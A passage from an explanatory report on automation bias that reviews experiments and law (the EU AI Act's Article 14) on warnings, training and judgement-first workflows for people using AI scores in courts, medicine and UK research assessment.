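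Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to estimate how likely defendants in 50 past cases were to reoffend and to decide whether to grant bail. The warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

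The result hardly changed when Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. Having participants first decide without seeing the prediction also made no difference to bail decisions, and neither did including more violent crimes among the cases.

A yes-or-no decision can hide a small effect, because someone's estimate of the risk may change without crossing the point at which they would refuse bail. The participants were also lay people deciding on bail, while the court wrote its cautions for judges passing sentence, who might understand them better. Even so, the experiment does not support the court's expectation that such warnings help people weigh a score correctly.

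Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tested stronger measures. When they gave participants feedback and paid them for being right, the effect was small and only weakly significant. When they added strong graphical warnings, participants became clearly less likely to follow the machine's advice, but they reduced their reliance most when the advice was closer to the truth, which is when they had more reason to follow it.

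A separate experiment with 225 online workers tested only the caution about minority offenders. The workers' predictions of whether defendants would reoffend were correct 54.2% of the time without COMPAS scores, 51.0% with them, and 53.5% with both the scores and the caution. These differences could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so the workers would have done better by copying its predictions.

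Despite these figures, the scores did influence the workers. In a follow-up, the researchers lowered the scores by up to three points for some workers and raised them by up to three for others. The workers' risk ratings for the same defendants averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones. People can therefore be anchored by a prediction and still make poor use of its information, and a general warning addresses neither problem well.

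### Physicians trained in AI

A few lines of text are a weak intervention, and training might do better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual reference sources.

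One group received the model's diagnoses unchanged. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six diagnoses shown to the other group. Viewing the AI's answers was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants looked at them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Reviewers scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given the unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice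 and 76.1% with flawed advice.

After 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, physicians given bad advice still did much worse than those given good advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap was harm from the wrong answers and how much was the benefit of three correct answers that the group given bad advice never received.

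A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added on-screen cues to training. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of the cases. The treatment group saw how accurate the model was on a standard test, which resembled an ordinary warning. They also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models.

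Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, but the case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, because it gave physicians a reason to check a particular recommendation. Neither a general warning nor an average accuracy figure can do that.

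The traffic light also comes from AI, and physicians may have followed it instead. This works when the checking models detect the error. Errors that researchers plant in one model's answers may be easy for other models to detect, but a model's own mistakes are more likely to be shared by similar models. A green light on a shared mistake could make over-reliance worse.

### Awareness as a legal duty

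Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education and recruitment. It requires the companies that develop these systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

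Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider can design the interface and write the instructions, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases each person handles, what training they receive and whom they answer to. Article 26 requires this organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. They think the organisation should share the duty, and that the law can plausibly be read as already requiring this.

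Laux and Ruschemeier's second criticism is that providers may think a notice is enough to meet the duty, such as a sentence about automation bias in the software manual. They reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a measure that leaves people just as biased as before would not meet that requirement. The experiments with court-style cautions suggest that a notice alone often would not meet it either.

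Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, because the person might have made it without the machine. Proving bias usually requires an experiment or evidence from many decisions, and in some fields people disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias or check time stamps for signs of rushing. This evidence would show whether the conditions encouraged over-reliance, but not whether over-reliance had changed a given mark.

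The Act also mentions only the risk of relying too much on AI output, not the risk of rejecting output that is correct. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers might protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to reject the AI's output too often. They suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk to keep decisions in human hands. That priority is defensible, but rejecting an accurate prediction can harm a student or job applicant as much as accepting an inaccurate one.

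Another gap is that the Act exempts some systems that check work people have already done from its high-risk rules. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk and must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide whether a system qualifies before they sell it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. The duty to make people aware of this tendency does not apply to exempt systems.

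The duty in Article 14 has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

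The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards before the rules apply. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with evidence about what reduces it. They suggest the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, though they doubt legislators would require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

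### Practice, feedback and accountability

Training may work better when people experience an AI's mistakes than when they only hear about mistakes in general. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, an experiment in which 24 people managed faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who encountered occasional failures of the aid during training later checked more of the relevant evidence before accepting its advice, though their checking was still incomplete. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

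The experiment had only 24 participants, so its estimate of the benefit is imprecise. It also measured checking soon after the training, so it does not show whether the habit would last through months of work with an AI that was nearly always right. The habit may well fade, since every correct prediction gives an assessor another reason to stop checking. An organisation relying on this kind of training would probably need to repeat it.

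Seeing an error may not help an assessor who doesn't recognise it. Early errors made no clear difference in the emissions task, and *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a similar result with physicians, whose willingness to accept diagnostic suggestions did not depend on whether the first ones they saw were correct. Training exercises should therefore reveal each planted error after the assessor responds to it and explain what she could have noticed.

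That explanation may matter more than the reminder to be careful. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as cognitive biases do. Sánchez also notes that training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent results. This fits the earlier findings that experience seemed to help when it gave people reasons to doubt a particular suggestion.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* illustrates how knowing what to check could help users. It describes software that guided nurses with no ultrasound experience in scanning the heart. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% adequate for assessing the size of a large vein leading into the heart. A user who knows these figures can concentrate her checking on the vein. For automatic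 measurements, the review also recommends looking at where the software has placed its markers and measuring again by hand if the placement is doubtful.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written by representatives of five radiology societies, calls it essential to teach users the limits and risks of AI. It also recommends testing the AI on local patients and monitoring its accuracy over time. These measures show where the AI goes wrong, and without that information a trainer can offer little beyond a general warning.

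Accountability is another possible remedy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This laboratory experiment provides little evidence of how long the effect would last among professionals who answer for their decisions every day. In simulated flights, working pilots who felt more accountable also checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because more careful pilots feel more accountable.

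The effect probably depends on what assessors must justify. Requiring them to justify only marks that differ from the AI score would encourage them to agree with it, so it is safer to require them to explain every mark using evidence in the paper. The Wisconsin court's requirement that judges give independent reasons follows this approach, but it is weaker when the judge has already seen the score, because the judge may then notice mainly the facts that support it.

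Feedback and planted errors are harder to use in research assessment than in medicine, because often no later event reveals the correct mark. An organiser could instead use papers whose marks several experts had independently agreed on, and show assessors deliberately altered AI scores for some of them. Afterwards, the organiser would tell the assessors which scores were altered and how far each assessor had followed them.

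If half the practice scores were altered to be wrong but the real AI erred on only one paper in twenty, assessors might become so suspicious that they rejected more correct scores than wrong ones. At the AI's real error rate, an assessor would need to mark about 100 practice papers to meet five errors. Organisers could save time by including more errors, provided they told assessors the real rate and included enough correct scores that anyone who rejected every score would do badly.

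## Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's

In a judgement-first workflow, assessors record their own score before they see the AI's, whereas warnings and training leave the AI score in view and are meant to change how assessors respond to it. With this workflow, the assessor in the earlier example would read the paper, enter 60, see the predicted 80, and then keep her mark or revise it, perhaps to 66.

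This sequence comes from research on advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, calls it a classic framework because comparing a person's answers before and after the advice shows how much they relied on it.

The AI score for a paper cannot anchor the assessor's provisional mark, because she records that mark before seeing the score. The score can still anchor her final mark. Recording a provisional mark therefore improves decisions only if having committed to, say, 60 helps her respond well to an AI score of 80. She should change her mark if the AI score reflects something she missed, and keep it if the AI is wrong.

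### Second readers in radiology

Radiologists have worked this way for decades. In the late 1990s, US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammography as a "second reader". The radiologist read the mammogram unaided, switched on the software's marks, and looked again at the marked spots before reporting.

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes between using AI as a second reader, where radiologists make their own judgement before seeing its results, and as a "concurrent" reader, where they can see its results while interpreting the scan.

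Radiologists who use software as a second reader to look for lung nodules do significantly better than radiologists working alone, according to Gleeson and colleagues. But second reading is slow, because radiologists have to go back over a scan they have already interpreted and dismiss the software's false alarms. The guide calls this extra step a "time-thief" for experienced radiologists, who find most nodules unaided.

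Concurrent reading spread because it removes the second pass. Several studies of lung scans found it faster than second reading, with only slightly poorer performance. However, results vary, and many of the studies tested a single task. A department with a backlog of scans might well accept that trade-off between speed and performance.

An AI meant to serve as a concurrent reader can easily become the first reader in practice. In the aneurysm experiment, for example, the radiologists looked at the AI's markings before the original images. Gleeson and colleagues worry that young radiologists on call may start basing their reports on the AI's results. When their guide appeared, regulators had not licensed any system for that use.

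### Veterinary radiologists in two workflows

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows with experts doing their usual kind of work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. A working AI model gave its confidence in each finding and showed a red flag when it reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise them.

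The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the score-first group and 89% in the judgement-first group. The gap is small partly because any one dog has few of the 33 findings, so the assessors and the AI agree on many absences. When the AI flagged a finding, the score-first group reported it 71% of the time and the judgement-first group 65%.

A sharper test compares findings just above and just below the confidence threshold for a flag. A finding with 59% confidence is almost as likely to be real as one with 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists report findings like the second much more often, the flag is probably the reason. At the threshold, the estimated probability of reporting a finding jumped by 0.24 in the score-first group and 0.11 in the judgement-first group.

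Even the 0.11 probably overstates the effect of the flags on the judgement-first group, because those radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. In 47 of those revisions, they added a finding the AI had flagged, about 4% of all the flagged findings they saw. Some of their jump at the threshold may therefore reflect real differences between the findings on either side of it. The difference between the two groups, 0.13, is a better estimate of what showing the flags from the start adds.

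The early flags had little effect on the reporting of the most serious findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the reporting rates were 67% in the score-first group and 65% in the judgement-first group. For less urgent flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

The AI was 94% accurate, the score-first group 91% and the judgement-first group 90%. Fogliato and colleagues also analysed separately the findings on which they expected experts to agree most, because the correct answer was most reliable there. On these findings, the score-first group was correct more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and the judgement-first group was correct more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%).

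At face value, judgement-first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. It would then raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. The differences are well within the margin of error, so the threshold of a third is only a rough illustration. But it shows why higher accuracy when the AI is wrong is not enough to justify the rule.

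Recording a diagnosis first did not detectably slow the radiologists down. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds in the judgement-first group and 139 in the score-first group, and the averages were 189 and 191. But radiologists' times ranged from about a minute per image to more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay. The judgement-first group felt slower, rating the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found the AI useful on fewer images (17%, compared with 36%).

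The score-first group also seemed to take disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the judgement-first group. Radiologists in the judgement-first group tended not to pursue the disagreement because they had already decided.

With only 19 participants split between two groups, a few unusual radiologists could have produced many of these differences. Fogliato and colleagues used a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance and estimated before the experiment that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they expected. The clearest result is that revisions were rare, but it comes from just eight people.

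### Laypeople who answer first

Larger experiments with lay participants have given the rule more support. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online workers how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Another 732 workers estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Statistical models made better predictions than the workers in both tasks, so Green and Chen measured how much of the gap each way of presenting the predictions closed:

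gain = (score with the model's help − unaided score) / (model's score − unaided score)

Workers who saw the model's prediction from the start closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for loans. Those who gave their own answer before seeing it closed 60% and 82%, the best results of any arrangement in the experiment.

Most of this improvement occurred before the workers saw the prediction for the case. People who never saw the model scored 0.750 for defendants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judgement-first group scored 0.772 with their provisional answers and 0.782 with their final ones. The provisional answers thus accounted for more than two thirds of the gain for defendants, and for three quarters of it for loans. Green and Chen think the workers learned to make better predictions themselves by seeing the model's predictions for earlier cases.

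This helps accuracy but makes assessors' marks less independent of the AI's. If the AI consistently undervalues some kind of research, assessors could learn to do the same in their provisional marks, so those marks can't fully replace a blind sample.

Green and Chen also found that workers in the judgement-first group did not rely more on the model when its predictions were better. The workflow did reduce one racial disparity. Relative to the model's predictions, workers in the score-first group rated Black defendants' risk 2.3 percentage points higher than White defendants', compared with 0.6 points in the judgement-first group.

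Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared answering first with two other ways of making people think before they see advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

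When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, workers who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three slower designs. People with no AI found the right ingredient in these meals 49% of the time. That share was 8% among workers who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% with the slower designs, which therefore undid a little under half of the harm.

The slower designs did not improve accuracy over all the meals, which was 57% with them and 56% with immediate advice. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, the gain on those must have come with a loss of about five points on the others. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs that reduced over-reliance most tended to get the worst ratings from users.

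Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled the experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and judged their guilt, seeing an AI assessment either before or after making their own judgement.

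Agudo and colleagues found that wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before making their own judgement. The seven testimonies for each defendant all pointed to the same verdict, so participants had good reason to reject a wrong assessment. The result supports recording a judgement first when the evidence is clear and the AI contradicts it. It is weaker evidence for doing so when a competent person could reasonably reach either answer.

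Other experiments with lay participants found no benefit. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants made much the same bail decisions whether or not they had first decided without seeing the prediction. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Fogliato that detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two workflows.

### Doctors who see the AI's answer first

Two experiments with doctors support showing the AI's judgement first. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to interpret 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right on 70% of them. Among less experienced doctors, those who gave their own diagnosis first ended up with 63% correct, while those who saw the AI's diagnosis first ended up with 83%. Among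 more experienced doctors, the figures were 68% and 82%.

Even if these doctors kept all of the AI's correct answers, they must have corrected about 40% of its wrong ones to reach 82%, so they cannot simply have copied it. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the AI's diagnosis replaced the doctor's own quick first impression and gave her something to examine critically. However, different doctors worked in each order, and the experiment used only 20 ECGs. The AI-first group never gave unaided diagnoses, so it is impossible to check whether they were simply better at reading ECGs.

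The second experiment avoided this problem by having each of 12 radiologists use both orders. It used 240 knee scans and an AI that was right on 80% of them. When the AI gave only its diagnosis, the order made little difference. The less experienced radiologists got 84% right when they answered first and 81% when the AI answered first, and the more experienced ones got 85% in both orders.

The gap appeared when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had most influenced its diagnosis. Less experienced radiologists were then 73% accurate when they answered first and 83% accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. For more experienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 86%. Cabitza and colleagues found that the highlighting made radiologists who had answered first more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so an explanation can apparently lead people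 to abandon a correct answer they have already recorded.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The radiologists first read 75 cases, giving their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. At least 30 days later, they read 100 cases, including 50 from the first round, with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start.

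In the first round, the radiologists disagreed with the AI on an average of 22.6 of the 75 cases and switched to its diagnosis in 4.6 of them, or 20.4%. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before they saw the AI's diagnosis to 66.2% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. On the 50 shared cases, the radiologists were right 65.7% of the time when they answered first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

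The order made more difference to time. Radiologists took a median of 145 seconds per shared case when they answered first and 116 when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. The workflow may not explain all of this 29-second gap, because the radiologists had already seen these scans once. Before the second round, Chen and colleagues also showed them how accurate they and the AI had been, which could have changed both their speed and how much they relied on the AI.

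Experts sometimes do better when they see the AI's output only after making their own judgement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help with scoring sleep recordings, where users mark brief arousals from sleep. Their counts improved much more when they used the AI as a quality check after scoring than when they had it from the start, with undercounting about 24 percentage points lower. Most users still wanted it from the start.

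The kind of revision may explain some of the difference. A sleep scorer who missed an arousal only has to add it to her count, whereas a radiologist who accepts the AI's diagnosis over her own must admit that she was wrong. The veterinary radiologists partly fit this pattern, since two thirds of their few revisions added something they had left out.

### Anchoring on one's own first answer

The rare revisions suggest the main problem with the rule, which is that an assessor's own recorded number protects her from the AI's but can also anchor her. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, students' estimates similarly stayed too close to the results of their first few multiplications.

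Both explanations of anchoring predict that an assessor who records her own mark first will be less influenced by the AI's. On the adjustment account, an assessor who finds any mark from 55 to 72 defensible has no reason to move from her own 60, which is already in that range. On the selective accessibility account, recording a 60 makes the paper's weaknesses easier to recall, and she may then read the AI's 80 as a claim to argue against.

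Committing to a judgement can also make it unpleasant to revise. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on sunk costs and on people's reluctance to contradict themselves. They also cite a study in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had led to better results.

People may also worry about how a revision looks to others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation, and answered again. When a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they accepted about 14% fewer of its recommendations. A research assessor might likewise keep her first mark to avoid seeming dependent on the software if her panel chair can see both marks.

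Keeping a first answer can be reasonable, because the assessor has read the paper and her mark is evidence about its quality. In the prostate study, when radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis, they were right 44.4% of the time. The choice was between cancer and no cancer, so the AI was right in the other 55.6%. The radiologists under-used the AI, but not severely, since accepting every AI diagnosis would have got them only about two more of the 75 cases right.

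Laypeople seem much more willing to change their answers. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis from a description of symptoms and then heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it. They changed their answer in 23.5% of all trials, and the odds of a change were about 230 times higher after a contradiction than after a confirmation. They also decided quickly, taking an average of 6.0 seconds after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation.

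These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise. Still, they suggest that recording a judgement first does little to protect novices, the group most swayed by AI scores, because they easily give up their first answer. They also suggest that experts keep theirs even when the AI is right.

Some changes to the procedure might make assessors more willing to revise their first answer. The assessor could record a range, such as 55 to 65, and not show it to the rest of the panel. She could also write down the evidence for her view, much as the machine learning conference ICLR requires reviewers to write their own assessments. If the AI's score differed from hers, she would then have specific evidence to recheck, not just a number. None of the experiments described here tested these changes.

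### Delaying the score without recording a judgement

If commitment causes the second anchor, it might be better to delay the AI score without asking for a provisional mark. The assessor would read the whole paper first, then see the score and give a single mark.

An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) suggests that anchoring is weaker when people read the relevant information before seeing the anchor. In it, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile after seeing background information and an anchor that was clearly too high or too low. Some saw the anchor before the information and others after it, and nobody recorded an estimate between the two. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor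 came first and 0.68 when it came second.

Wu and colleagues report this as a medium effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79. Either way, the later anchor had less influence but still had some. In a second experiment, the order mattered more when people had to remember a six-digit number at the same time. Assessors with a heavy workload may therefore benefit most from reading the case first.

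Buçinca and colleagues' results also fit this idea, because they found no significant difference between answering before seeing the AI's advice, requesting the advice, and waiting 30 seconds for it. People may form a view while they wait, even if nobody asks them to. But each group was small, so one design could still be noticeably better than the others.

Delaying the AI's score does not guarantee that the assessor has formed a view before seeing it, and it leaves no first mark from which to calculate a weight of advice. Showing the score only on request has the same problems, and the assessor can also request it immediately.

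When an AI supplies ideas as well as scores, delaying access to it can also lose the benefit of those ideas. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams a product design task with separate stages for finding ideas and choosing among them. Some teams had a language model for 15 minutes in the first stage, and others had it for 15 minutes in the second. Experts rated the work of the teams with early access 0.62 standard deviations more creative than that of the teams with late access, who did no better than teams with no AI.

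The early teams had about 20 ideas to choose from, compared with about four for the late teams. An AI score doesn't widen an assessor's options, so we can learn little from this result about hiding a predicted mark. It is more relevant to software that lists possible flaws in a paper, since such a list might be more useful while the assessor still has time to check them.

### When the rule is worth its cost

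How much the rule helps depends on the accuracy of the AI relative to the assessor. Suppose an assessor's marks are typically 10 points from the right one. The AI's errors are unrelated to hers, and her final mark is a mixture of her own view and the AI score, with weight w on the AI. Her typical error is then:

error = √[(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × (AI's typical error)²]

Suppose also that she gives the AI score a weight of 0.3 when she records her own mark first and 0.5 when she sees the score from the start. The table shows the resulting errors for one assessor, and for the average of a five-person panel whose members make unrelated errors of their own but see the same AI score. Without AI, the typical error would be 10 points for one assessor and 4.5 for the panel.

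| AI's typical error | One assessor, judgement-first | One assessor, score-first | Panel of five, judgement-first | Panel of five, score-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (worse than the assessor) | 9.2 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 points (equal) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 5 points (better) | 7.2 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

When a single assessor records her own judgement first, an AI that would have made her assessments worse improves them slightly instead. She loses little by following this rule when the AI is as good as she is, but a good deal when it is better, because she misses much of the improvement it could have made.

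The experiments fit this only loosely. The veterinary AI was better than the radiologists, and the group that recorded its judgement first was slightly less accurate, though not detectably so. Green and Chen's models were also better than the people who used them, yet answering first still helped, apparently because people learned from the earlier predictions. The ECG readers did far better when they saw the AI's answer first, even though the AI was only about as accurate as the experienced doctors.

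The results favour the rule more in the panel columns. Averaging five marks cancels much of the assessors' separate error, but not an error they all took from the same AI score. Judgement-first therefore does better for the panel even when the AI is as good as each assessor, and nearly as well when the AI is better. In practice assessors share some errors of their own, which would reduce this advantage.

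Limited evidence suggests that real experts show the same pattern. The veterinary radiologists agreed with one another more in the score-first workflow (0.55 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this partly reflects the influence of seeing the same AI scores, so it doesn't necessarily mean their judgements were more reliable. In the prostate study's judgement-first round, the majority vote of the eight radiologists was right on 73.3% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the AI alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, their majority vote was right on 75% and the AI on 76%. The gap in the first round is only three cases, and the two rounds used partly different scans.

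Before an AI has a track record, an organisation may not know which row of the table applies. Judgement-first records can help it find out, provided it can establish the correct marks for some of the cases. It could also treat the AI as a separate reader whose score the first assessor never sees. Cabitza and colleagues found that the doctors in their own study did better when they saw the AI's answer first. They still recommend having doctors answer first when a hospital introduces an AI and at regular intervals afterwards, because those answers would show whether the AI was still adding anything and whether the doctors were losing their skills.

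## The UK proposal to hide AI scores until a panel has nearly finished

A panel could hold back all its AI scores for months, until it has settled most of its marks, rather than holding back each one for a few minutes as in a judgement-first workflow. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) at the University of Wolverhampton proposed a version of this in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, written for the UK's four higher education funding bodies, which were considering whether AI could help with scoring in the REF. They advised against using AI scores yet, but set three conditions for revealing them if the funding bodies went ahead anyway.

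### How a REF panel scores research

The funding bodies use REF results to help decide how to share out around £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team running the next exercise. Universities submit "outputs", about 82% of which are journal articles, and more than a thousand experts spend about a year assessing them. The experts sit on 34 sub-panels, one for each subject area, grouped under four main panels. REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* keeps this structure for 2029.

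Assessors judge each output's originality, significance and rigour, and grade it from 1* to 4*, with 0 for work that does not qualify. When Thelwall and colleagues estimated the financial effect of a grade, they counted a 4* output at full value, a 3* output at a quarter of that, and anything lower at nothing. Moving a paper from 3* to 4* therefore quadruples its financial value, so even a small influence from an AI score near that boundary can have a large effect on funding.

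An assessor reads the output and discusses it with a colleague before they agree a grade. Some sub-panels use a third reviewer, and many work internally on a finer 13-point scale. In the 2021 exercise, assessors in 11 of the 34 subject areas could also consult citation data, mostly to break ties.

The grades are only fair if one assessor's 3* means the same as another's. Sub-panels therefore run calibration exercises near the start of the assessment phase, as REF 2014's *Expert panels* describes, but those exercises do not make scoring fully consistent. Panel members told the Wolverhampton researchers that early scores in 2021 had needed substantial calibration, partly because assessors in at least two subject areas had rarely used the extreme scores. The computing sub-panel apparently used software to correct for differences in strictness.

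Universities see only the distribution of their grades in each subject and a few sentences of feedback, not the grades of individual outputs, and they cannot challenge the result. If an AI score led a sub-panel to grade a paper 3* instead of 4*, nobody outside the sub-panel could find out.

### What the 2022 system could predict

The Wolverhampton system learned from the panels' provisional REF 2021 scores. The researchers had scores for 148,977 journal articles and gave the system about 1,000 pieces of information about each, including its citations, its journal's citation rate, its authors' track records, and words and phrases from its title, abstract and keywords. The words seem to have helped mainly by showing which journal the article came from, or that it used a respected method such as a randomised trial. Adding information from the full text, where the researchers could get it, did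 not improve accuracy.

The researchers trained the system on half of the articles published between 2014 and 2018 and tested it on the other half, counting everything below 3* as a single grade. It predicted the panel's grade with 65–72% accuracy in the subjects where it did best, which included clinical medicine, physics and economics, but did little better than guessing in the arts and humanities. For comparison, the researchers roughly estimate that when two authors submitted the same article in the same subject and the human panel evaluated it separately, the two grades matched about 86% of the time.

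The system also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right, and these estimates were fairly reliable. Using them, Thelwall and colleagues could pick out 2,879 articles on which the system was 85% accurate. But they thought these might be the easy cases that an expert could grade quickly anyway, such as a heavily cited trial by a large team in a leading journal.

These figures describe the technology of 2022, before universities had ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have tried the same task with language models, which can read an article and don't need REF scores to learn from. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School, using the REF's instructions to assessors. The models scored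 each article 30 times in each set-up, and the average scores correlated moderately with ratings from the department's own reviewers.

The correlation was moderate whether the models received the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the articles' quality rather than evaluating it, since nobody can check an article's methods from its abstract. The models' written reports were also more general and repetitive than the experts'.

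Earlier studies that Langfeldt and colleagues review found that language models tend to bunch their scores in the middle and upper part of the scale, and to score higher than people do. A panel shown a predicted score of 3.05 would therefore learn almost nothing from it without knowing where it ranks among the model's scores for comparable articles.

The Sheffield experiment used one department's articles, and its correlation with departmental ratings cannot be compared directly with the older system's 65–72% accuracy. The researchers ran the models in March 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results may well understate what a panel could get today. Universities are also interested in AI scoring. Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, tested ChatGPT on scoring and ranking papers for the internal reviews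 that universities use to choose what to submit.

### Replacing assessors or supporting them

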